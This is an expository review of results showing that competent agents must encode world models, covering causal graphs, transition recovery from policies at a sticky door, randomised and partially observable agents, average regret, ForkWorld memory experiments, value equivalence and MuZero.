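The researchers trained networks to predict the next state in three simulated tasks. In one, agents have to pass each other in a narrow corridor. The training data came from expert demonstrations in which they replaced a varying share of the agents' actions with random ones. They then used an algorithm to search the data for causal relationships, and used the resulting graph to weight the inputs to some of the networks. Another network learned from the same data without a graph.

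Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate graphs made better predictions when the agents behaved in unfamiliar ways. But training with a larger share of random actions improved both the graphs and the predictions. When Ghosh and colleagues compared models trained with the same share, the link between graph quality and prediction disappeared. The network without a graph did just as well when it could observe the full state.

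The graph did help when networks could observe only part of the state and when the environment's layout changed. Networks given a corrupted graph did worse than networks given no graph.

Random actions made a much larger difference. As their share rose, the prediction error for agents following an adversarial policy fell by up to a factor of 100 in the navigation task. Without random actions, a network can have trouble separating the effect of an action from the circumstances that usually prompt it. Ghosh and colleagues describe a driving model that learns to accelerate when the car beside it moves, though the reason to accelerate is that the light has turned green. But too much randomness made the models worse at predicting altered environments.

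These results are compatible with the theorem, which does not require a robust agent to have an explicit graph. When a network sees the full state and the actions are partly random, learning to predict the next state involves learning what the actions do. The order of events also shows the direction of causation. The network without a graph may therefore have learned much of the same causal information in another form.

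The experiments are weaker evidence about agents trained on reward, because these networks learned from their prediction errors. The graphs were also estimates, and perfect graphs might have helped more.

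## Competence at many goals requires a model of how the world changes

Richens and Everitt kept the goal fixed and varied the environment, while Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They prove that if an agent can achieve enough different goals, its policy must encode the environment's transition function to within a known error. Their theorem allows the agent's actions to change the environment, so it covers robots and game-playing agents, which Richens and Everitt's causal theorem left out. But the proof relies on an unusual kind of goal, and their experiment used agents that already had a world model.

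### Goals made of sequences and alternatives

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses actions at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions.

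The simplest goals specify a set of acceptable states or actions and whether the agent must reach it now, at the next step or eventually. An agent may have to achieve several of these goals in order. If it misses a sub-goal due at the next step, the whole sequence fails. A goal can also include alternatives, any one of which is enough. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

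Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair is a sequence of actions, each of which has to work. If the repair is likely to fail, the robot should find an engineer instead, so to do well, it must compare the two options.

The agent can be suboptimal. For every goal up to depth *n*, an agent with a failure rate of *δ* succeeds with a probability at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best policy. For example, if the best policy for a goal succeeds half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 45% of the time.

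### How accurate the model must be

For any such agent, an observer can use the policy to estimate every transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P}-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The table gives this limit for a transition with a true probability of 0.3.

| Goal depth | Largest error if the failure rate is 0.1 | Largest error if the failure rate is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
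| 10 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

An agent that consistently does even a tenth as well as it could on goals 1,000 steps deep must encode a fairly accurate model. But halving the model's error takes goals about four times as deep, and guaranteeing an error below 0.01 with a failure rate of 0.1 takes a depth of about 4,700 steps.

The error bound is zero for transitions that are certain or impossible, but for rare transitions it can be larger than the probability itself. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the bound at depth 100 and a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.015, so an estimate of zero would fall within it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited depth may not need to learn about unlikely transitions.

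### Ten pushes at a sticky door

Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes, and an observer wants to work this out from a robot's choices. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Turn left, then push the door ten times, with at most *r* successes.
- Turn right, then push the door ten times, with more than *r* successes.

The robot's first move reveals which alternative it has chosen, so the observer doesn't need to watch the pushes. Because the robot can always get back to the door, its chance of success depends only on how often the door opens, and can be calculated from the binomial distribution.

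| *r* | Chance of at most *r* successes | Chance of more than *r* successes | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left at *r* = 3, the median number of successes. It would switch there only if the door's chance of opening were between about 0.26 and 0.355. With 100 pushes it would switch at 30, and the range would narrow to about 0.296–0.306. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition function.

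A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 can choose the worse alternative only if that alternative's chance of success is at least 90% of the better one's. The two chances aren't that close in any row of the table, so this robot also switches at 3. The observer has to allow for mistakes, which widens the range slightly, to between about 0.25 and 0.365. A robot with a failure rate of 0.9 could switch anywhere from 1 to 5.

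Each push uses two sub-goals, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the result. The first move adds one more, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, and a goal of depth 10 allows only four pushes. At depth 21 the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.15, which is much looser than the range the observer can work out. The guarantee is loose because it comes from an inequality that uses only the mean and spread of the number of successes. Richens and colleagues show that when the failure rate is small and the goals are deep, the error shrinks faster, roughly as *δ*/√*n* plus a term proportional to 1/*n*.

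This procedure derives a model from a policy and its goals, whereas planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a model and a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine an agent's goal only by observing its behavior in several environments. Similarly, recovering the model requires observing the agent's behavior under several goals.

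Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". Model-free training adjusts a policy without building a separate world model. The theorem shows that an agent can't become competent at all these goals without acquiring the information in such a model. This doesn't rule out model-free training, because the resulting policy could encode the model implicitly, as even a table of stored answers could. If an environment is too complicated for any method to learn a good model of it, no method will produce an agent that reliably achieves deep goals there.

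### Why one-step goals reveal so little

Richens and colleagues also consider agents whose goals must all be achieved by the next step, such as "be in the workshop" or "be in the workshop or the yard". They prove that even an optimal policy for such goals puts no limit on what any single transition probability could be.

When the delivery robot takes the ramp to reach the workshop, its choice shows only that the ramp is at least as likely as the lift to get it there. The proof uses the case where the two are equally likely to work. If every action had the same effect, every choice would be optimal, so no set of choices can rule out any probability of success between 0 and 1.

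Harwood and colleagues found that an optimal policy for a single goal carries information about the environment. It can do so without narrowing down any individual probability. For example, knowing that one probability is at least as large as another rules out many combinations of the two, but it doesn't rule out any value for either one alone.

The adjustable bet is harder to reconcile with this theorem, because it also lasts only one step but reveals a probability. Unlike the one-step goals, the bet has a prize that can vary in size and a known value of zero for declining. The agent therefore compares an unknown chance with a known number, whereas the robot choosing between the ramp and the lift compares two unknown chances. Giving the workshop and the yard different values would not solve this, because the robot could still take either the ramp or the lift if they had the same effect.

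A blog post, *Turns out general agents contain world models*, gives another one-step example, in which a player chooses between two bets on one roll of a ten-sided die. One bet pays $50 if the die shows 1, and the other pays an adjustable amount if it shows anything else. An accurate player switches to the second bet when it pays more than $5.56. A player who switches at $10 is betting as though the chance of a 1 were one in six. Both bets depend on the same chance, so the ratio of the payouts at the switch gives the odds the player is acting on.

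Ten pushes at a door work the same way as the bets, even though each alternative either succeeds or fails. Both alternatives depend on the same door, so raising *r* makes one easier and the other harder, which has the same effect as changing the payouts. Repetition therefore provides adjustable odds, which goals like "be in the workshop" lack. Richens and colleagues conclude that world models become necessary only for agents with multi-step goals. This is true of the goals they consider, but the bets show that an agent's choices can reveal what it must know even over a short horizon.

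An observer can also learn more from one-step goals by seeing how highly the agent values each action, as well as which one it chooses. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an agent's memory contains enough information to estimate these values for a family of one-step test goals, and proves that the local transition probabilities can then be approximately reconstructed from that memory. If reaching the workshop is worth 1, the value of taking the ramp is 0.8, the probability that it leads there. This is a stronger assumption than that the agent chooses well, since an agent can rank its actions correctly without knowing what any of them is worth.

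### An experiment on agents that already had a model

Richens and colleagues tested their approach in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes from any state. The agents learned from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length.

The researchers used a simpler procedure than the one in the proof. They had an agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. At the sticky door, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.028, while the chance of two successes in a row is 0.09 and of three is 0.027. An accurate robot therefore prefers two successes to ten failures, but ten failures to three successes. From these choices, an observer can work out that the door opens between about 25% and 30% of the time.

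For each agent, the researchers found the greatest depth at which its average failure rate was 0.04. The average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of this depth, as does the theorem's limit on the error. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked, which suggests that good average performance can be enough.

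The table shows the average error for three lengths of training.

| Steps of experience | Questions up to depth 10 | Up to depth 100 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

An important limitation is that, according to the paper's appendix, each agent learned an explicit model of the environment from its random walk and then calculated the best policy for each goal from that model. To choose between two runs, it compared their estimated probabilities under the model. The recovery procedure used only the agent's choices, but the agent computed those choices directly from the stored numbers that the procedure was meant to recover.

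The results fit this explanation. Beyond depth 100, deeper questions hardly reduced the error, but more experience reduced it a lot. The remaining error was probably in the agents' own models. A random walk of 10,000 steps samples each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 samples gives an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the lowest error in the table.

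The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a world model from an agent's behaviour, even when the agent is far from perfect. It does not show that training on many goals produces a world model, because the researchers built one into every agent. The conference poster *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues) presents the experiment as a way to apply the results "to real agents", which seems to overstate what it shows. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in an environment of the same size, but its agents also planned with a learned model.

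Richens and colleagues offer a reading of the theorem that suits such agents better. If an observer assumes that an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, rather than in the real environment, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. But this reading assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

A stronger test would apply the procedure to a network trained only on reward, with many goals and no built-in model.

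### Are the goals questions about probability in disguise?

"At most three successes in ten pushes, or more than three" sounds more like a question about how often the door opens than something a person would want done. If the theorem requires an agent to answer such questions correctly for every transition, the answers may unsurprisingly contain the transition probabilities. Cifuentes describes the goals in the proof as encoding information about the probability. Written out in full, "at most three" is a list of 176 acceptable sequences of success and failure, and "more than three" is a list of the other 848.

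Richens and colleagues point out that although the theorem refers to every goal up to a certain depth, the proof needs very few of them. Recovering one transition probability takes one goal per try. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, ten tries for each of the 2,000 probabilities would take about 20,000 goals. Halving the range of possible values with each try would reduce this number. By comparison, Cifuentes notes that the total number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Richens and colleagues also expect that many other sets of goals would work equally well.

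The objection is about the kind of goals the proof uses, which this reply about their number doesn't address. The small number may even strengthen the objection, because the agent's success at all its other goals plays no part in the proof. A robot could deliver every parcel perfectly and still not meet the theorem's conditions if it were bad at choosing between "at most three" and "more than three".

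A better reply is that simpler goals also work. The experiment's procedure uses only runs of successes and failures, and Cifuentes proves a version of the theorem that needs only goals with two alternatives. The error in that version shrinks in proportion to log *n*/*n*.

Whether everyday goals would be enough depends on how they vary. Suppose a robot can take several parcels to the workshop by the ramp or one by the lift, and fails if any parcel ends up in the yard. If each parcel arrives with probability 0.8 by the ramp and 0.5 by the lift, the robot will prefer taking three parcels by the ramp (0.51) to taking one by the lift, but not four (0.41). It would make the same choices if the probabilities were 0.64 and 0.25. Squaring both probabilities never changes the robot's choice between two goals of this kind, however many parcels they involve. Greater depth therefore does not help if every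 goal requires the same outcome from each action.

The ambiguity disappears if some users want parcels delivered to the yard. The ramp's chances of leading to the workshop and the yard must add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, seven workshop deliveries in a row (0.21) are slightly more likely than one yard delivery. If they are 0.64 and 0.36, even three in a row (0.26) are less likely than one yard delivery. It is quite ordinary to want opposite results from the same action on different occasions, so the theorem does not depend entirely on artificial questions about probability.

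But ordinary training may not provide enough of these comparisons to determine the probabilities precisely. At the sticky door, the chance of 100 failures in a row is about 3 in 10 quadrillion. An agent trained only on reward would almost never achieve such a goal, so it could not learn by trial and error when to prefer it to a run of successes. The agents in the experiment could choose correctly because they calculated the answer. Goals like "at most 30 successes in 100 pushes" avoid this problem because an agent would achieve them about half the time, but they also look the most like questions about probability.

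### Changing goals compared with changing environments

An observer can find a probability by varying either an agent's goals or its environment and looking for the point where the agent's choice changes, but the two methods reveal different things about the world.

| | Many goals, one environment | One goal, many environments |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer adjusts | The number of successes required | The mixture of interventions |
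| What the agent is told | The goal | The change to the environment |
| What the choices reveal | The chance of each next state after each action | The causal model of everything that influences the goal |
| What can remain hidden | Which of two simultaneous variables causes the other | Variables that do not influence the goal |

Richens and colleagues claim that changed environments require strictly more knowledge. They base this claim on an example in which one variable causes another within the same state.

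The icy ramp and its warning lamp fit this description. Suppose that each morning there is a 20% chance that the ramp is icy and the lamp is lit, and otherwise there is no ice and the lamp is off. In one building, ice triggers the lamp. In another, the lamp shares a circuit with the ramp's heater, and turning the lamp on cuts off the heat and causes the ice. The transition function is the same in both buildings, so every policy has the same chance of achieving any given goal in either one, however deep the goal is. A robot that was perfect at every goal in one building would be perfect at every goal in the other, so we can't tell from its choices whether the ice lights the lamp or the lamp causes the ice.

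To cope with an electrician who forces the lamp on, the robot would need to know the direction of causation, which none of its goals required. Competence at many goals still requires some causal knowledge. If the robot could switch the lamp on itself, the result would be part of the transition function, and a goal could depend on whether the ramp then froze. Goals can require the agent to know the effects of its own actions, but not the effects of outside changes it can't bring about. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge their agents need.

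The claim that changed environments require strictly more knowledge also assumes that both agents have to deal with the same variables. The robust agent in Richens and Everitt's theorem can ignore the workshop fuse, but an agent competent at every goal has to know about it, since some goals depend on it. So an agent that satisfies one theorem may lack some of the knowledge the other requires.

Yamin and colleagues vary both the goals and the environment, and do not tell the agent which environment it is in. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state for the same goal, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between them when it reaches that state. Suppose the ramp leads to the workshop 80% of the time in one building and 20% of the time in another, while the lift gets there half the time in both. The robot must remember enough from its earlier trips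 to tell the buildings apart. A single mark meaning "good ramp" or "bad ramp" would be enough, though it contains neither probability.

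## Do the results survive chance, hidden states and uneven performance?

The theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents that never choose at random, see the whole state and keep their failure rate under the same limit on every goal. Many trained agents meet none of these conditions. Later papers relax these conditions and find that, in most cases, a competent agent must still have learned something about its environment. But the guarantees are weaker, and an agent that knows nothing can satisfy some of the relaxed conditions.

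### An agent that tosses a coin

At the sticky door, which opens on 30% of pushes, the robot turns left to aim for at most *r* successes in ten pushes and right to aim for more than *r*. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide. Exactly one of the two results will happen, so the robot succeeds half the time. Even the best policy can succeed at most 100% of the time, so the robot's failure rate is never above 0.5, whatever the value of *r*. The robot would behave the same way at a door that opens on 90% of pushes, so its choices give no information about either door.

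A deterministic robot can't hedge this way. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, it has to avoid an alternative that is almost impossible.

Cifuentes proves that the result still holds for randomised policies if the failure rate *δ* is below one half. The observer now looks for the value of *r* at which the robot becomes more likely to turn left than right. A robot equally likely to make either move succeeds half the time, which is not often enough if the better move's chance of success is above 1/(2(1 − *δ*)). For a failure rate of 0.1, this threshold is 0.56. The robot must therefore favour right at *r* = 2, where turning right succeeds with probability 0.62, and left at *r* = 3, where turning left succeeds with probability 0.65. For a failure rate of 0.4, the threshold is 0.83, so the robot could switch at 2, 3 or 4.

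After *n* tries, the error is at most

$$|\hat{P}-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}}+\frac{2L}{3n}+\frac{1}{n},\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

*L* grows without limit as the failure rate approaches one half. The table compares the two theorems for 100 pushes at the sticky door.

| Failure rate | Largest error, deterministic robot | Largest error, randomised robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
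| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | No limit |

The observer also has to repeat each question or read the probabilities directly from the policy, because a single choice no longer shows which move the robot is most likely to make.

Cifuentes compares this trade-off to testing whether a number is prime, where a fast randomised method relies on simpler mathematics than the fast deterministic one. The cut-off is one half because the proof uses two-way choices. A robot guessing among five alternatives, one of which was certain to be right, would succeed only a fifth of the time, so goals with more alternatives might extend the result to higher failure rates.

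### Goals with only two alternatives

Cifuentes proves a version of the theorem for goals with two alternatives, such as *r* successes in a row or *n* failures in a row. An optimal robot prefers the successes as long as *Pʳ* is greater than (1 − *P*)*ⁿ*, so the value of *r*/*n* at which it switches to the failures gives the ratio log(1 − *P*)/log *P* to within 1/*n*.

For example, the robot at the sticky door prefers 29 successes to 100 failures, but prefers 100 failures to 30 successes. The ratio must therefore be between 0.29 and 0.30, so the door's chance of opening is between about 0.297 and 0.302. Converting the ratio to a probability can multiply the error by a factor of order log *n*, so the overall error is of order log *n*/*n*.

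This is very precise, but such long runs happen too rarely for training on reward to correct a wrong choice. The theorem still counts that choice as a serious mistake because the failure rate is relative. A robot that chose 100 failures over 29 successes would have a failure rate of about 0.5, even though it would almost never succeed either way.

This version also covers only deterministic agents, so it doesn't automatically combine with the result for randomised agents. It too requires a failure rate below one half, though Cifuentes thinks the technique probably works at any failure rate.

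### Goals about states the agent cannot see

Cifuentes also extends the result for randomised policies to agents that receive only an observation, which may be the same in several states. The limit on the error doesn't change, even if every state gives the same observation.

This is because the goals in the proof require very little skill. Suppose the robot is blind and has to push the sticky door ten times, with no deadline. If it moves at random, it will eventually reach the door and push it ten times. Each push works 30% of the time whether or not the robot can see the door. The best policy is therefore to turn left or right and then wander. The only decision is the first move, which depends on how often the door opens.

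Randomness can be essential when a robot has no memory and can't tell two places apart. Suppose two rooms look identical, but the way forward is left in one and right in the other. A robot that always turns the same way will get stuck in one of them, while one that turns at random will eventually get through both.

The blind robot can also achieve its goal without knowing that it has done so, because the goal refers to the true state of the door. It could learn the right first move by trial and error only if it were rewarded by a scorer that can access that state. This could be done in a simulator but would be harder in a real building.

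Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends on these features of the goals. If agents had to achieve their goals quickly, wandering would no longer be optimal and the theorem might be false. If goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent might not need to know the true transition probabilities. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, those probabilities would not affect the best policy. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover from an agent with goals of this kind.

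Goyal and Yadav give a partial answer in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. They assume that episodes can restart, so an observer can recreate a history and test the agent again from the same point. Under this assumption, they prove that an agent optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. Restarts that only approximately recreate the agent's situation add a small, bounded error but greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

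A model can predict observations without identifying the true states. If two parts of the yard look identical and always lead to the same later observations, a robot can predict everything it will see without telling them apart.

### Good performance on average

Nayebi replaces the requirement to do well at every goal with a limit on average regret. The proof starts from a simple fact about choosing between two alternatives:

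$$\text{regret}=\text{probability of the wrong choice}\times\frac{\text{better chance}-\text{worse chance}}{\text{better chance}}$$

At the sticky door with *r* = 3, turning left succeeds with probability 0.65 and turning right with probability 0.35. Turning right therefore lowers the chance of success by 46% (0.30/0.65), and a robot that does so a fifth of the time has a regret of 0.09. With *r* = 0, the wrong choice lowers the chance of success by 97%, so the same error rate gives a regret of 0.19. Low regret requires the robot to choose correctly when one option is much more likely to succeed, but hardly constrains its choice when the two are close.

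To estimate the door's chance of opening, the observer adds up the robot's probability of turning right for every *r* from 0 to *n*, subtracts a half and divides by *n*. An optimal robot turns right at 0, 1 and 2, so the estimate is (3 − 0.5)/10, or 0.25. For the coin-tossing robot, the estimate is 0.5 for every door.

Nayebi then considers questions like these about every transition in the environment. If the average regret is $\bar\delta$, the average error is at most

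$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}+\bar\delta\,\frac{1+2\gamma}{4\gamma}+O\!\left(\frac1n\right)$$

Here *γ* is any number between 0 and ½. A question is lopsided if the better alternative's chance is at least ½ + *γ*, and close otherwise. The first term allows for close questions, which become a smaller share of the total as *n* grows, and the second allows for mistakes on lopsided ones. With *γ* = 0.25, the bound is about 1.73/√*n* + 1.5$\bar\delta$, plus a term of order 1/*n*.

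The second term does not shrink as *n* grows, so deeper goals can't make up for the mistakes that judging by average regret permits. Suppose a robot facing 100 pushes at the sticky door switches at 40 instead of 30. It gets ten of the 101 questions wrong, and its average regret is about 0.07. The observer's estimate is 0.395, which is off by about 0.1. Richens and colleagues judge a robot by its worst answer, which is a much harder standard to meet than an average, and would give this one a failure rate of 0.98.

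The test set contains on the order of *n* × *A* × *S*² questions, where *A* is the number of actions and *S* the number of states. With *n* = 50, 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 100,000 questions.

Averaging over so many questions can hide complete ignorance. A robot could always turn left, as if every outcome were rare. For a transition with probability *P*, it would get roughly a fraction *P* of the questions wrong. The probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so *P* averages 0.05 and the robot's average regret is at most about 0.05. In a world of 1,000 states with long enough tests, that figure would be about 0.001.

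The observer would estimate every transition probability as zero, and the average error would be only 0.05, because most of the true probabilities are small. This is consistent with the theorem, but it means that low average regret shows little about an agent unless that regret is well below 1/*S*.

Uneven performance also makes it harder to know which parts of a recovered model to trust. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent is not competent at every goal in the set, an observer can construct an incorrect model that also fits the agent's behaviour.

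### Effects of actions, but not counterfactuals

If the agent's choice of action counts as an intervention, the recovered probabilities also describe what its actions cause. Nayebi shows that they still do not generally determine counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

Suppose the ramp and the lift each lead to the workshop half the time. In one building, a hidden switch either opens both routes or blocks both. In another, the switch opens exactly one. Each switch resets at random before every trip. If a robot takes the ramp and reaches the workshop, the lift would also have worked in the first building but not in the second. Both buildings have the same transition function, so a robot could be optimal for every goal without knowing which building it was in.

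The problem disappears if every action has a certain result, because the transition function then gives the result of each alternative exactly.

### What the agent has to remember

Nayebi uses bets about future observations to test agents that can't see the whole state. Each test pairs a fixed series of actions with a possible result, such as taking the ramp and seeing the workshop. The agent first reports whether the result will occur. The environment then runs the actions, and the agent succeeds if its report was correct.

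An agent with low average regret must usually bet correctly when the odds are not close to even. But even optimal bets of this kind don't reveal the probabilities, because an agent should bet the same way on a chance of 0.6 and a chance of 0.9. So Nayebi also lets the agent choose between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning. Varying that chance reveals the probability, as varying the prize did in the adjustable bet. With *K* evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error is at most 2$\bar\delta$ + 1/(4*K*²). With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.001, the typical error would be at most about 0.07.

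These tasks are even closer to direct questions about probability than the goals at the sticky door, because the agent only has to make a forecast and doesn't have to carry out a plan.

The memory results concern histories that end in the same observation but require opposite bets. In the earlier example of two buildings, the ramp leads to the workshop 80% of the time in one and 20% in the other. A robot with the same memory in both must bet the same way, so its average chance of success is 0.5. It could have achieved 0.8, so its regret is 0.375.

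Nayebi extends this argument to several kinds of task, each with its own assumptions.

| Tasks | What low regret requires | Extra assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Histories with the same last observation | Memory rarely merges histories that require opposite bets | The tests include enough bets whose correct answers differ clearly between the histories |
| Separate blocks of tests | Memory preserves the distinctions needed in every block | Each block includes tests that reveal those distinctions |
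| Changing regimes | Memory tracks the current regime when it affects the bet | The regime reverses the correct answer to the same test |
| The same tests given to two agents | The agents' memories make the same distinctions, perhaps with different labels | Regret approaches zero, neither memory makes unnecessary distinctions, and the tests reveal every relevant difference |

Nayebi calls the result for separate blocks "informational modularity", but it does not show that the agent has separate parts. An agent that needed to remember two yes-or-no facts could store them together as a number from 1 to 4. Informational modularity is therefore much weaker than the modularity of Kashtan and Alon's evolved circuits. The guarantee is also weak for rare tasks, because complete failure on a block that makes up 1% of the tests adds at most 0.01 to the average regret.

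Nayebi compares memory of a changing regime to emotions that influence behaviour across many tasks, but a single stored label for the current regime would satisfy the theorem.

The result about convergence between agents needs the strongest assumptions. Like Wentworth's theorem about summaries, it assumes that memory holds nothing unnecessary. Even then, it implies only that the two agents agree on which confident bets each history requires, and they may store different probabilities.

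### When nobody announces the environment

Yamin and colleagues prove that when an agent has to work out which environment it is in, its memory must differ between environments that call for different actions. How much it must differ depends on how far a mistake lowers the agent's score. Suppose every good policy passes through a fork where a wrong turn loses 0.5 points, and the agent scores at most 0.05 points below the best policy in each environment. Ignoring any discount for delay, it can take the wrong turn at most 10% of the time in either environment. If two equally likely environments call for different turns, an observer who knew how the agent's memory varied between them could use that memory to identify the right one at least 90% of the time.

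ForkWorld is a small grid built to illustrate the theorem. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent's goal is the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half the episodes, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. The agent sees its position and its goal, but usually isn't told whether the controls are swapped. It earns 1 point for reaching the correct end and loses 0.01 for each move.

The researchers trained six kinds of agent on reward for 5,000 episodes, with eight runs of each. Some used recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of what they have seen. After training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal activity at the fork, to predict whether the controls were swapped. They also trained a separate network to predict the next position from that activity and the chosen action.

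| Agent | Success rate | Classifier accuracy on later visits | Error predicting next position at the fork | Error if the prediction ignores internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Last three observations, with actions | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, observations only | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, with actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
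| No memory, told about the controls | 1.00 | Not reported | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent, told about the controls | 0.78 | Not reported | 0.00 | 0.52 |

Memory clearly helped the agents that had to discover the controls. The recurrent agent that was told about the controls did no better than the best recurrent agent that wasn't, so the recurrent agents' remaining failures probably come from difficulties in training. The agent without memory scored below the 50% it could have achieved by guessing and sticking to its guess. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to conflicting training signals, which left it wavering at the fork.

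On the first visit to the fork, the classifier's accuracy was only 0.48, because nothing in the corridor reveals whether the controls are swapped. The experiment therefore doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem's standard is the best policy for an agent that already knows which environment it is in. An agent that reaches the fork without that knowledge has to guess, so it can't perform close enough to that standard in both environments. The theorem applies only when the agent can find out which environment it is in before the choice matters, or when finding out barely lowers its performance.

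The high accuracy on later visits is also weaker evidence than it looks. The classifier used 200 episodes for each combination of goal and controls, but movement in ForkWorld is deterministic, every episode starts in the same place, and the trained agents always took the action they rated highest. The 200 episodes for each combination should therefore be identical, leaving only four distinct episodes per trained network. A classifier using 64 internal signals can easily separate four episodes.

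These agents learned from reward without a built-in model, unlike those in the experiment by Richens and colleagues. The results suggest that the agents' memories differed once they had tried the controls, but do not show whether a network used one signal for swapped controls for both goals or had a separate memory of what to do in each case.

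## What a model may leave out when goals do not test it

An agent in ForkWorld has to remember whether its controls are swapped. But if none of an agent's goals depends on the difference between two outcomes, its world model can confuse them without hurting the agent's performance. Some successful agents are designed with models that don't distinguish such outcomes. A model that works for every goal takes more experience to learn, and an agent with limited capacity may do better without one.

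### Models that give the same values

Suppose a robot drops a parcel down a chute, and it lands in the red bin with probability 0.7, in the blue bin with probability 0.2 and on the floor with probability 0.1. If a parcel in either bin is worth 1 and a parcel on the floor is worth nothing, using the chute is worth 0.9. Any model that assigns the two bins a total probability of 0.9 gives the same value.

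| Model | Red bin | Blue bin | Floor | Value if either bin counts | Value if only red counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Bins reversed | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Never blue | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A second goal that assigns value only to the red bin rules out the two false models. It fixes the red bin's probability at 0.7, which leaves 0.2 for the blue bin and 0.1 for the floor.

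Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general definition. It uses the Bellman update, a standard step in calculating how much each state is worth. Given a function $v$ that assigns a value to every state, the update for a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\right]$$

where $A$ is the action the policy chooses in state $s$, $r$ is the reward, $S'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount for delay. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

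Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models, and the true model always stays in it. But a new function shrinks the set only if it isn't a weighted sum of the existing ones. For example, a goal that rewards parcels on the floor would not rule out any more models of the chute, because its value is always 1 minus the value of the "either bin" goal.

In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the transition function has 1,900 free probabilities. If the policies between them try every action in every state, each new function can remove 100 of these unknowns, one for each state and action. After 19 suitable functions, only the true model is left. (Grimm and colleagues put the number at 20, but the rule that probabilities add up to 1 does the work of one function.)

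Knowing the values of more policies does not always make up for having only one goal. Letcher and colleagues prove that, in some environments with as few as four states, no single goal is enough to identify the transition function, even for an observer who knows the value of every policy at every discount rate. In the chute example, a parcel stays where it lands, so later actions make no difference and the discount rate only rescales the value. The observer therefore learns only one weighted sum of the three probabilities, which is not enough to work out two unknowns.

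### MuZero and new policies

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, is the best-known agent with a model trained only to predict reward, value and policy. It planned with this learned model and matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero, which planned with the true rules of Go, chess and shogi.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes MuZero's three networks. The first turns the current observation into a list of numbers. The second takes those numbers and an action, and produces new numbers and a predicted reward. The third uses the numbers to predict the agent's policy and the total future reward. MuZero chooses its moves by using these networks to search through possible sequences of actions.

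During training, MuZero runs its model through a sequence of actions from real play. It compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted policy with the results of its own search, and the predicted value with the rewards that followed plus a later value estimate. The model's internal state doesn't have to match the next board position or screen image.

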